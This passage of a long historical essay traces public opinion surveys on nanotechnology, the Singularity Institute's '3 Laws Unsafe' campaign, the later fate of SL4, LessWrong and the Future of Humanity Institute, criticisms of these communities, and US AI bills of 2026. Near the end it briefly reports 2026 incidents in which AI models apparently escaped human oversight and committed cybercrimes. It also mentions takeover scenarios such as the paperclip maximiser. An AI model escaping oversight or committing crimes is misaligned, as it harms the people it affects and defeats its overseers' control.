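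One reader looked through several of the site's articles and called them "pretty worthless", quoting a passage about an AI that repeatedly improves its own intelligence. This idea was the part of the argument that mattered most to the institute and was furthest from anything in the film. Potus98 made fun of the flyer by imagining a Slashdot reader asking someone out for coffee after the film to talk about AI ethics.

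Five days later, MetaFilter's *Et tu, C3PO?* (2004) began with deaths caused by factory robots and asked whether to make the Three Laws compulsory. Someone answered that this was probably impossible, because nobody could define "human being" or "harm". Many people could evidently see the problem for themselves once somebody raised it, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign added.

"3 Laws Unsafe" gained attention, the first stage of mobilisation, and the institute was organised enough to get a site running within about ten weeks. Readers who discussed the Laws mostly agreed that they would fail, but many probably thought so already, and they did not agree on what to do instead. The campaign made no demand on a company or a government, though Hibbard had urged the same community to build a movement for regulation only a year earlier. On Slashdot, TheTXLibra wrote that humanity could not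 safely pursue AI much further without a major change in its philosophy. The institute was not offering to slow down, and in the bulletin that announced the campaign, Emerson was recruiting programmers for a team to build "the world's first artificial general intelligence" once the institute had proved that the result would be good for everyone.

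## What surveys and press studies show about public opinion

In Foresight Institute's *U.S. Public Sensible About Nanotechnology* (2004), a press release issued on 22 July, six days after the Singularity Institute's campaign reached Slashdot, Christine Peterson commented on a new national survey. Few respondents had picked runaway nanobots as the most important risk to avoid, and Foresight had long argued that deliberate abuse of nanotechnology was a bigger problem. Peterson said that the institute's messages had "come through loud and clear". If she was right, an organisation that did much of its work online had influenced American public opinion.

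### How many people had heard of nanotechnology

Most people had hardly heard of nanotechnology, so Foresight's messages about it are unlikely to have reached them. In *Nanotechnology and the Public*, Flagg (2005) reviewed 20 studies for a network of science museums. She found that fewer than half of adults in the United States, Canada and Britain had heard of nanotechnology, and no more than a fifth could give any definition of it.

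The British figures come from face-to-face interviews that the research company BMRB conducted with a representative sample of 1,005 adults for the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering. BMRB reported the results in January 2004. Only 29% had heard of nanotechnology (40% of men and 19% of women), even though newspapers had reported Prince Charles's supposed fear of grey goo less than a year earlier. In all, 19% of those interviewed could offer a definition, whether right or wrong.

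Of those who offered a definition of nanotechnology, 68% thought it would make things better and 4% thought it would make them worse. In CORDIS's *UK public opinion survey reveals nanotechnology's small profile*, a news item from the European Commission's research service, Nick Pidgeon of the academies' working group calls this a little surprising, given the press reports about grey goo. But only about 190 people had offered a definition, so the 4% is about eight people, and people who can define a new technology are probably keener on technology than most.

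Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie ran the American survey that pleased Peterson. It was the first on nanotechnology to question a representative national sample by telephone. Flagg gives the sample as 1,536 adults, but Macoubrie's *Informed Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology and Trust in Government* (2005) gives 1,250. About 80% of respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. On average, they judged only one of three true-or-false statements correctly, which is worse than guessing, presumably because many said they did not know.

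Dietram Scheufele and Bruce Lewenstein surveyed another 706 American adults by telephone in 2004. According to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech in U.S.*, about a quarter said they had never heard of nanotechnology, even after the interviewer explained it, and 16% felt at least somewhat informed. In a less formal study of 1,500 people, some thought "nano" was a Spanish word or a name for a grandmother.

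These figures undermine Peterson's claim. Cobb and Macoubrie's interviewers told people what nanotechnology was and then offered them a short list of risks. Someone who had first heard of the subject a few minutes earlier could choose surveillance over nanobots, so the choice doesn't show whether Foresight had influenced it.

### Which dangers people feared

When Cobb and Macoubrie asked people which of five risks was the most important to avoid, 32% chose the loss of privacy through surveillance, 24% a nanotechnology arms race, 19% nanoparticles building up inside the body, and 14% economic disruption and job losses. The fewest people chose self-replicating nanobots. Each person could choose only one risk, so some of those who chose privacy may also have worried about nanobots.

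Other researchers asked about runaway machines, or about human extinction, in different ways:

| Survey | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2001 | Agree or disagree that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threaten to make humans an endangered species | 9% agreed |
| Cobb and Macoubrie, 2004 | Choose the most important of five risks to avoid | 12% chose the uncontrollable spread of self-replicating nanobots |
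| Scheufele and Lewenstein, 2004 | Agree or disagree that nanotechnology may lead to the uncontrollable spread of tiny self-replicating robots | 16% agreed |
| Macoubrie, 2005 | Write down their own concerns | None of the 17 categories of concern was about self-replicating machines |

William Bainbridge conducted the earliest survey, posting it on the web in 2001, and 3,909 volunteers answered. His statement about humans becoming an endangered species repeats the subtitle of Joy's essay almost word for word, so it comes close to directly testing whether respondents shared Joy's fear. Far more of them, 57%, agreed that human beings would benefit greatly from nanotechnology.

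The volunteers selected themselves, so their answers are a poor guide to what the public thought. They are better evidence about people who followed science on the web, who were more likely than most to have come across Joy's essay or the arguments on Slashdot. If those arguments had persuaded many of their readers, more than 9% of this sample should have agreed with the statement. But the wording may have kept the figure down. The statement combined three technologies and used the present tense ("are threatening" humanity), so a person who expected the danger in 2030 could reasonably have disagreed.

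The most common fear in 2004 was loss of privacy, which had little to do with grey goo. When Scheufele and Lewenstein asked about risks one at a time, 60% of respondents agreed that tiny surveillance devices might reduce privacy. Flagg reports that people in American and Canadian discussion groups raised the same worry without prompting. She links the Americans' concern to the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that expanded government surveillance powers. People seem to have connected nanotechnology, which was unfamiliar, with a political argument they already knew.

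The 24% who chose an arms race are better evidence for Peterson's view, because Foresight had stressed deliberate misuse. Macoubrie also reports that in 2004, 152 people who read about possible developments mentioned military and "evil doer" risks most often. But she found that they reasoned mainly from what they knew of earlier technologies. With a war in Iraq and the attacks of 2001 still recent, they could easily have thought of weapons without Foresight's influence.

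In May and June 2005, Macoubrie brought together 177 people in Cleveland, Dallas and Spokane, gave them material to read about nanotechnology and its regulators, and asked them to write each concern on a card. They listed 426 concerns, of which the most common were unknown consequences, poor regulation and harm to health, at 13% each. Participants often mentioned past failures, such as asbestos, DDT and the painkiller Vioxx. The reading material described existing and expected products, which may have made people less likely to raise fears from science fiction.

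These groups' views on policy gave little support to either Foresight or its opponents. After the reading and discussion, 76% called a ban on new nanotechnology products an overreaction, and only about 8% supported one. The ETC Group had been demanding something close to a ban since 2003. Foresight had relied on voluntary rules for machines much more dangerous than these products, but only 11% thought voluntary standards would be enough, and 55% wanted government controls that went beyond them.

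### Readers of *Prey*

Crichton's novel *Prey* reached far more people than any mailing list, so an effect on its readers should be easier to find. Cobb and Macoubrie found that 8% of their sample had read the book or talked about it. These people did not differ significantly from the rest of the sample in how they weighed the risks of nanotechnology against its benefits.

However, 8% of the sample is only about 120 people. In a random group of that size, a percentage can easily be off by nine points in either direction, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. It also put people who had read the book and people who had only discussed it in the same group.

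Joachim Schummer looked for an effect of *Prey* in 2004 Amazon data on which books the same customers bought. If the novel had made its readers anxious or curious about the real technology, some of them should have bought a factual book about it. Schummer found no direct link between the novel and any non-fiction book. More generally, readers of popular books on nanotechnology did not tend to buy science fiction about it, or vice versa.

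The test is clever, but it could have missed many curious readers. *Prey* was a bestseller, and its buyers probably bought so many other bestsellers that a few thousand purchases of a specialist book would hardly show. Readers could also have borrowed a book from a library or read Drexler's chapter on the dangers for free on Foresight's website, and neither would appear in Amazon's records.

The chapter *Public Perception* uses a study of museum visitors to argue that the frightening scenarios of Drexler, Joy and Crichton were "simply a sideshow". In 2002 a researcher interviewed 41 groups of visitors at Chicago's Museum of Science and Industry. Nanobots were among the applications the visitors knew best, but the visitors saw only benefits in nanotechnology. Some did have general fears about any new technology. Museum visitors probably like science more than most people do. Still, their answers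 show that people could know about nanobots without fearing them, so familiarity with the idea isn't reliable evidence of alarm.

### What newspapers printed

The American press took little notice of nanotechnology in the 1990s, when sci.nanotech was busy. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, counted mentions of "nanotechnology" in popular publications in the Lexis-Nexis database. The yearly figure rose slowly through the decade to 183 in 1999, then jumped to 423 in 2000 and passed 1,750 in 2003. Most mentions in the 1990s were in reports of scientific breakthroughs and technological possibilities. The count therefore measures interest in the whole field rather than fear of grey goo.

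Bennett and Sarewitz suggest several reasons for the jump in 2000. Research was growing quickly, the federal government had launched a large programme, and universities were probably promoting their own work to get a share of the money. They think Joy's essay was perhaps equally important, because journalists could contrast the catastrophe it described with the utopia described by promoters. They say this is partly speculation, and the yearly totals don't show how much each cause contributed. Even if the essay caused much of the increase, the online forums would have contributed little, since Joy had taken his ideas mainly from books and conversations.

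They also say that scientists' criticism soon pushed the scenario out of most mainstream discussion of nanotechnology's effects on society. In their view, scientists attacked the idea so persistently because, if machines could copy themselves uncontrollably, there would be a strong case for giving up some research. Scientists found that unthinkable, they argue, and so had to call such machines impossible. This may explain the tone of some attacks on Drexler, but it doesn't show that the scientists were wrong.

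British press coverage of nanotechnology depended heavily on one famous person. Anderson, Allan and colleagues concluded in *The framing of nanotechnologies in the British newspaper press* (2005) that a celebrity's involvement may be crucial in making an issue newsworthy and in shaping how newspapers later present it. Joy's standing had helped his essay in much the same way. Mailing lists had members who could argue about replicators in detail, but hardly any were prominent enough for their opinions to make news.

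The prince's effect on press coverage is hard to measure because two studies of that coverage start only about four weeks before the *Guardian* explained his supposed fears on 29 April 2003. Petersen, Anderson and colleagues, in *Nanotechnology in the news*, examined national newspapers from 1 April 2003 to 30 June 2004. Wilkinson, Allan and colleagues, in *From uncertainty to risk?*, covered the period from the same date to July 2006, and also asked scientists and journalists how the press had represented risks to health.

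### The problem of attributing influence

Macoubrie asked the people in her 2005 groups where they had heard about nanotechnology, and let them name several sources. Public television and radio made up about 18% of the answers, magazines 17%, conversation with another person 17%, and science fiction 12%. The internet made up 0.6%, or about one answer in 170.

The figure is good evidence that few people had learned about nanotechnology directly from an online forum, but much weaker evidence about indirect influence, because people tend to remember only the last step by which an idea reached them. Someone who read a newspaper's website might have answered "newspaper". A friend who mentioned nanotechnology in conversation might have read about it on Slashdot, and a magazine writer might have started with Foresight's website.

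A second difficulty is that three of the possible influences, Crichton, Joy and sci.nanotech, had all drawn on Drexler. Even if half of Americans had told Cobb and Macoubrie that they feared grey goo, researchers would not have known whether they had learned the idea from the novel, the essay, the ETC Group or the newsgroup.

Asking the same question before and after an event would help show whether the event changed opinion. The nearest example comes from Europe. In 2002, 29% of about 15,000 people surveyed in the European Union thought nanotechnology would improve life over the next 20 years, and 53% did not know. In 2005, roughly half of about 33,000 people asked a similar question expected a positive effect, and 40% did not know. *Prey*, the ETC Group's campaign and the headlines about Prince Charles all came between the two surveys. They did not turn Europeans against nanotechnology,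 though optimism might have grown more without them. The two samples also covered different countries, because ten more had joined the Union in 2004.

Cobb tested cause and effect more directly by varying the information that people heard in the telephone survey. Those who heard about health risks became less hopeful, and those who heard about health benefits became less angry. But no version changed attitudes by more than about 10%. A few sentences from an interviewer are a much weaker influence than months on a mailing list, so regular subscribers may have changed their minds far more, but there were too few of them to affect a national survey.

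A survey of the public could easily miss influence on the few people who write laws. Foresight's safety rules reached Congress in 2003, when most Americans could not have explained what nanotechnology was.

### The missing surveys on AI

No survey from before 2005 appears to have asked the general public whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Bainbridge's statement about an endangered species comes closest because it mentioned robotics, but it also mentioned genetic engineering and nanotechnology, so people's views on robotics can't be separated from their views on the other two.

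The Extropians' poll of 2002 and the comments on Slashdot don't show what the wider public thought, because they came only from people who had chosen to take part. Hibbard had no survey to support his claim that the public already feared intelligent machines. No measurements show whether SL4 or "3 Laws Unsafe" changed public opinion about AI.

### Toumey's forecast

Some observers expected the public to turn against nanotechnology once more people had heard of it. In *Narratives for Nanotech*, Toumey (2005) tried to work out when that would happen. Nanotechnology had almost no history of public reactions, so he looked at two earlier technologies that had attracted extravagant claims.

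One was cold fusion, which two chemists in Utah announced in 1989 as a source of cheap, nearly unlimited energy. The claims failed, but Toumey found no public hostility to the technology itself. People had expected everyone to benefit about equally, and its failure gave no group power over another.

The other was recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. In the 1970s its supporters promised better medicines and crops, while critics warned of new plagues. When Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky experiments, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings and demanded to know why residents could not question research paid for with their taxes. The city council temporarily banned all such work, then allowed it with safeguards.

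Toumey concluded that nanotechnology would provoke a reaction at least as ugly if three conditions came together:

- Extravagant promises provoke equally extravagant fears.
- The technology causes great changes, or widens differences in wealth and power, while a small group controls it.
- The people developing it show disdain for public health and safety.

He thought the first was "well under way" and the second very likely. The third was undecided, because nobody had yet caught nanotechnology's developers creating a serious risk and hiding it. He also predicted that, even without all three, public attitudes would probably become more intense, coherent and prominent very soon.

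That prediction did poorly. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research programme in Washington, later published an online experiment with about 1,800 people. More than 80% of them had still heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Most Americans remained unfamiliar with it a decade after the forecast. In SCIMEP's *Public Perceptions of Nanotechnology* (2015), 62% of respondents answered at most one of three factual questions correctly, and people rated nanotechnology as both risky and beneficial.

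The later surveys don't refute Toumey's warning about the three conditions, since it applied only if developers behaved badly enough to meet the third. He was right to emphasize their conduct, because Macoubrie's groups also worried about regulators and companies that had failed before. But the comparison with Cambridge overlooked that residents there could object to a particular laboratory and had a council that could stop it. Nobody had built an assembler, so people who feared the technology had no comparable site to protest against.

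## What became of the communities, 2005–2026

By the time companies built powerful AI, people from the old mailing lists had a popular forum, a charity with paid researchers and an institute at Oxford University.

### From SL4 to LessWrong

In November 2006 Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about how people reason badly and how they could do better. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, its early contributors included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hal Finney and Anders Sandberg, so it reunited at least five people from the Extropians list, including Hanson. Yudkowsky used the blog to explain to any reader the basics that people on SL4 had preferred not to go over again. His posts served much of the purpose he had intended for his book on rationality.

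At the end of 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that a single project would leave the rest of the world behind. They did not settle it. Goertzel had told the SL4 mailing list in 2003 that this was the question that divided Hibbard from the Singularity Institute.

In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to launch LessWrong, a forum where readers could publish articles and vote on them. According to Rice, the forum initially banned discussion of the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI. Participants left SL4, and by 2011 LessWrong was roughly a thousand times as active as SL4.

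The Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. It found some of its supporters through fan fiction. Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which the young wizard thinks like a scientist. When the institute asked people who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it, only four named the story, but nobody has traced any donor to "3 Laws Unsafe". In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, gave the institute $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the technical research it had reviewed.

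### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. By then Bostrom was at Oxford, where he had impressed the computing entrepreneur James Martin. Martin gave the university more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of the gift paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), initially covering only a few researchers for three years. Ough describes Sandberg as one of the first people Bostrom hired. Drexler also joined FHI and stayed until it closed.

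Bostrom's position at Oxford gave him access that no mailing list could. He and Yudkowsky wrote a chapter for an academic handbook, and in 2015 he briefed a United Nations committee. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned that creating a superhuman AI might be humanity's last act, became a bestseller. Sam Altman, later the head of OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

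Some of the institute's influence is well documented. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano both spent time there before they helped create the method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. Ough says every major language model now relies on this method. Their time at FHI doesn't make the method the institute's invention, but FHI did bring such people into the field early. Ough thinks that without FHI the world would still have taken up AI governance, but later and with fewer experts.

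The warnings may also have encouraged the development of the technology they warned about. Ough suggests that Altman and others might have been less alert to the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the stronger claim that the same "doomer" writings inspired Altman to found OpenAI.

FHI got on badly with Oxford's philosophy faculty. Its staff complained that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into their account, while a former senior member said that being uncooperative had badly hurt FHI. The university froze FHI's hiring in late 2020 and closed the institute on 16 April 2024. In Ough's essay *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom says he wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

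### Why AI replaced nanotechnology as the main fear

In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which still covered advanced nanotechnology alongside asteroids and nuclear war. A few years later he began a book of his own on catastrophic risks, and the chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence*. Ough dates the shift in attention to AI to the early 2010s, when machine learning was recovering from a long slump. Public alarm came later. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) place the 2023 open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems, in the context of the worldwide frenzy over ChatGPT. Attention most likely moved from nanotechnology to AI because AI began to work while assemblers did not.

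Drexler and Phoenix's case for desktop factories had also made accidental grey goo less frightening, and nobody seemed close to building replicators as weapons.

People who expected superhuman AI also came to see the danger of nanotechnology as part of the danger of AI. Anyone who thought, as Bostrom had in 1997, that a superintelligence might quickly develop nanotechnology had good reason to worry about the AI first. Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser, ends much as grey goo does. An AI tasked with improving a paperclip factory turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into more factories.

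### Bostrom's 1996 email

In 2022 the philosopher Émile Torres came across a message Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23. Torres had once been a longtermist, someone who thinks effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, but had turned against the idea.

List members had been discussing offensive ways of speaking. Bostrom wrote that Black people are "more stupid than whites", and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He said he meant a difference in average IQ and did not think it fair to treat anyone badly, then used a racial slur to show how most people would hear him. He added that he and many others on the list would appreciate such bluntness, but that it might work less well with people outside the list. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

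Torres asked Sandberg whether the email was genuine, and Bostrom soon heard about it. In January 2023 Bostrom published the email himself, apologized for it, called it disgusting and repudiated it completely. He wrote that unequal access to education, food and healthcare was deeply unfair and sometimes led to differences in ability, but left it to others to debate whether genes also played a part. In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres called the apology perfunctory and argued that Bostrom probably still held the original view. Oxford suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

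Torres also points to a passage about "dysgenic pressures" in Bostrom's 2002 paper, "Existential Risks". Bostrom wrote there that if less intellectually talented people went on having more children, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Earlier eugenicists had used the same worry to justify forced sterilisation. Bostrom played it down, arguing that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow to matter. The email is still strong evidence of what he was willing to write at 23, and some evidence about the list, where he expected many people to appreciate it.

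### The critics

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their argument. They trace the ambition to build AI with general human abilities to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and say that supporters of such AI talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held to account for systems that harm marginalised groups.

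Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement of that name a Trojan horse for transhumanism. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the money and time available. In her account, the Extropians' libertarian politics and boundless optimism had become an embarrassment by the late 1990s. In 2002 James Hughes advised transhumanists to accept government action that would make new technologies safe and fairly shared. She argues that transhumanists then began to stress the dangers of these technologies while still wanting them. She compares this to inoculation, because admitting a weakness early protects the project from attack.

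Gleiberman has good evidence that transhumanists presented their aims as charity. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that superhuman AI could solve cancer, AIDS and world hunger, and that no other cause would do more good with a small gift. She is less convincing when she explains their talk of danger as a way to reassure the public and protect the project. Bostrom warned Yudkowsky in December 1998 that a superintelligence might not care about people. He did so on a list full of enthusiasts, more than three years before Hughes gave his advice, so he was hardly trying to reassure the public. Yudkowsky gave up his own plan when he changed his mind, and now wants nobody to build a superintelligence, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect the project.

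Ahmed and colleagues pay more attention to how the community works. They describe people with shared values who produce knowledge about AI safety in their own way, through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on their study and says that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. The risk is that the same people write the work, judge it and hire those who do it well. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that these researchers left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. SL4 had also gained freedom and lost outside criticism by keeping to itself.

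Peer review has not prevented bold claims with little support either. Bareis and colleagues read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found many such claims, including speculative calculations of when AI would pass a catastrophic tipping point. Some papers defined dangerous AI by its consciousness, which nobody knows how to measure. The result is embarrassing because Bareis and colleagues chose journals for their supposedly strict standards. But their search, run in September 2024, used phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". It would have missed technical studies of misbehaving AI that did not use those words, as well as the books and forum posts where people had made many of the original arguments.

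People who knew FHI disagree about its research as well. Carla Cremer, a former scholar there, told Ough that much of it was low quality and perhaps harmful, because it treated each risk separately and neglected the institutions that produce them all. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks at another institute, thought Bostrom had backed up his fame with serious research, but considered the paperclip maximiser outdated, since AI seemed to be developing as many systems rather than one that takes over the world.

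### Whether the origin of an argument matters

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online to debate the future of AI. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by a transhumanist who disagrees with Yudkowsky, describes the event as an Extropian revival. More said that everyone alive was dying of old age and that AI could help. He had made much the same argument against Joy in 2000. Other speakers preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for near certainty.

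Yudkowsky said that an AI could kill people without hating them if it wanted their atoms for something else. He now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because developers cannot see how their own systems work. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He dismissed Hibbard's call for regulation in 2003, but now wants governments to go further than either Hibbard or Joy suggested.

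More and Yudkowsky came from the same mailing list and reached opposite conclusions, so their background can't show which of them is right. If it discredits Yudkowsky's warning, it discredits More's reassurance equally. Brennan makes a similar point in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* about Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI developed without delay. The two share assumptions but differ in their politics, just as Republicans and Democrats do even though both accept elections.

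The warning is also older than the Extropians. In a 1960 essay quoted by Tech Policy Press, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more capable. Joy feared much the same outcome without sharing the transhumanists' hopes. Whatever people think of Yudkowsky, they can test his objection to Hibbard's happiness goal by working out what a machine with that goal would do.

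Nobody can check a forecaster's estimate of a 20% risk the way they can check an argument. Forecasters are asking to be trusted, so it matters more where their views came from. If fifty forecasters all learned to think about AI on one forum, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people who reached the same figure independently. The critics are right to look closely at how the community recruits and rewards its members.

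They are also right to look for values that readers may not share. In a 2003 paper that Gleiberman discusses, Bostrom calculated that colonising the nearby galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ extra human lives, over ten billion billion times the number of people alive today. He concluded that preventing extinction should come before speed, but with numbers this large, even a tiny reduction in risk could justify almost any sacrifice by living people.

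Brennan replies that the dispute between Torres and the longtermists is really about facts, because anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. Brennan is right about whether to worry, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, even without counting future generations. But philosophy still affects how much people alive now should give up to reduce the risk further.

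### Hibbard's proposals and the bills of 2026

In 2003 Hibbard wanted licences for powerful learning machines, inspectors inside design teams and controls on large computers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals in the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced AI evaluated and let the government block dangerous models.

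The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the closest to Hibbard's plan. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before the company released it or used it internally. The government would set safety standards, and could limit how fast a company's models gained abilities or the resources used to develop them. Like Hibbard's licences, the MONITOR Act would require approval, but before a model's release rather than before its construction. Independent organisations, not the government, would do the testing. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

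Hashim and colleagues describe the new proposals as regulating testing, release and the pace of development. Unlike Hibbard's plan, the proposals do not prescribe a goal for the AI. The SAFE draft also lets officials set limits as they go, whereas Hibbard proposed a fixed computing threshold.

Hashim's main complaint is that most of the SAFE draft would take 18 months to come into force. This is a milder form of Yudkowsky's worry about a hard takeoff. The draft partly addresses the complaint by giving the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development almost immediately.

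None of this shows that Hibbard influenced Congress. He borrowed the idea of inspectors from nuclear power, and legislators could easily have done the same. Other recent rules look more like the Foresight Guidelines of 2000. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. This approach leaves much to the companies' discretion unless outsiders check what they do.

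At least one writer on LessWrong, SL4's successor, thinks better of Congress than SL4's members did. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act, which, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, would have required large developers to undergo independent audits. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, praised how quickly they had turned a draft into a bill.

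### Campaigns with an addressee

On 16 September 2026 a coalition wrote to the leaders of the Senate to ask for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Neither Joy's readers nor "3 Laws Unsafe" had reached this stage of mobilisation, in which a group makes a public demand. The signatories included groups that work on AI risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. They all signed the statement that advanced AI poses "plausibly existential risks to humanity", which uses the term that Bostrom had defined in a transhumanist journal in 2002.

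In its letter, the coalition also cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. Hibbard seems to have been right in predicting that political pressure would become serious only when machines showed real intelligence. By December all three proposals left stronger state laws in place, as the coalition had asked, though there is no evidence that its letter was the reason. The revised FRONTIER Act still fell short of the coalition's minimum because it had no binding standards.

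The effects of earlier campaigns are clearer. Bareis and colleagues report that the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests, but the governor rejected it. They also note that the president of the European Commission repeated the centre's warning in a speech to the European Parliament.

Some people have protested in the streets. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, spoke at a 2026 protest called Stop the AI Race. After an attack that PauseAI condemned, Transformer suggested that such violence might have been foreseeable, because experts had warned of the danger before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. Twenty-three years earlier, when people were much less angry about AI, Hibbard had asked SL4 to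 support a broad movement.

Politicians now propose measures that once seemed hopeless. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, which would apply Joy's idea of relinquishment to a single technology. Kennedy and Josh Hawley also had bills, but senators said none of the proposals was advancing. By December, a poll for Transformer had found that voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down, but Congress had not passed any of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared.
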